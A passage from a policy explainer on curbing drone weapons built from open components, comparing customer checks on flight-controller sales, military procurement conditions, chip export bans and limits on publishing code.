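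If a bakery supplier orders 3,000 flight controllers for delivery to a freight company, the seller should ask what they are for, look up the company's owners and hold the order until it gets a convincing answer. The seller can also record serial numbers, so that if a board turns up in wreckage, investigators can trace the first buyer and the seller can stop supplying that buyer. EU law also requires exporters of certain sensitive goods to ban re-export to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most other countries.

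These checks are much less effective for small orders. If a seller receives 10,000 orders a year, 20 of them from people buying for armed groups, a check that catches half of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest customers would delay 10 dangerous orders and about 200 harmless ones. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance will be similar wherever dangerous buyers are rare. Whether the delays are worthwhile depends on how long they last and whether a rejected buyer can order the same board elsewhere, which is often possible with open designs such as Pixhawk.

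A shared register of suspicious buyers would make it harder for buyers who are refused by one seller to go to another. It would also give companies a lot of power over customers who might never learn why nobody will sell to them, so those customers would need a way to appeal.

### Conditions in military procurement

Armies are the easiest buyers to regulate, because their governments write the contracts. Procurement is when armies specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews and check that systems work as they should, according to the note for an event listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. At the event, SIPRI presented a report on how armies buy AI.

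For the armed version of the inspection drone, the army could require the manufacturer to:

- list every open component and its version, so that reviewers know what they are assessing
- test the target-recognition model in different weather and terrain, and report its errors
- keep records that allow investigators to reconstruct an attack
- submit any retrained model for approval before soldiers use it
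- obtain permission before selling the drone to anyone else

A supplier that ignores these terms can lose its payment or the next contract, which is a far stronger incentive than a sentence in a software licence. The volunteers behind the open components do not have to do anything. But the terms are only as strict as the army wants. In a country at war, such as Ukraine, people die because of delays, and a long list of terms could keep a useful weapon from soldiers who need it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons contains several of the safeguards that the United States helped remove from the UN text, according to Xinhua. The US government was revising the directive and had not published a new version by late September 2026.

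### How these measures compare with controls on code

| Measure | Whom it reaches | How well it can work | Cost to civilian users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 review | States in the Protocol, and others that choose to review | Depends on the state's honesty; no outside inspection | None |
| A future CCW instrument | States that accept it | Unknown; it may not be binding | Probably little |
| Performance limits on chips | Buyers of data-centre chips | Fairly well for large purchases, poorly for drones | High if the limit falls low enough to catch drone chips |
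| Bans on chip sales by destination | Factories in the banned country | Raises costs, but chips leak through third countries | Low in most countries |
| Customer checks | People who buy from careful sellers | Better for large orders than small ones | Delays and some wrongful refusals |
| Procurement conditions | Armies and their suppliers | Well, if the army enforces its contracts | None |
| Ban on military use in a licence | Companies that fear a lawsuit | Poorly against states and armed groups | Legal uncertainty and fewer contributors |
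| Limits on publishing code | Developers in the country that imposes them | Only before publication | High for students, small companies and volunteers |

Of these measures, legal review and procurement conditions burden civilians the least but depend the most on the good faith of the army concerned. They suit a government that wants its weapons to be lawful and worries about buying something it does not understand, but they offer no protection against one that is willing to have its drones attack petrol stations.

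Against hostile states, bans on chip sales have an advantage over controls on code because a weapons factory has to keep buying chips. Investigators who discover a smuggling route can close it and interrupt supplies, whereas a state that has downloaded an autopilot needs no further deliveries. The advantage is smaller against armed groups, which need few parts and can often use a finished consumer drone. To stop these groups, governments have to rely more on police work, sellers who report strange orders, and defences against drones, none of which requires closing code repositories.

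Regulating products still does not cover software that is itself close to a weapon, such as a complete program for assigning targets among armed drones. Such a program would need no special chip, and an armed group might get it without going through a seller or a procurement office.
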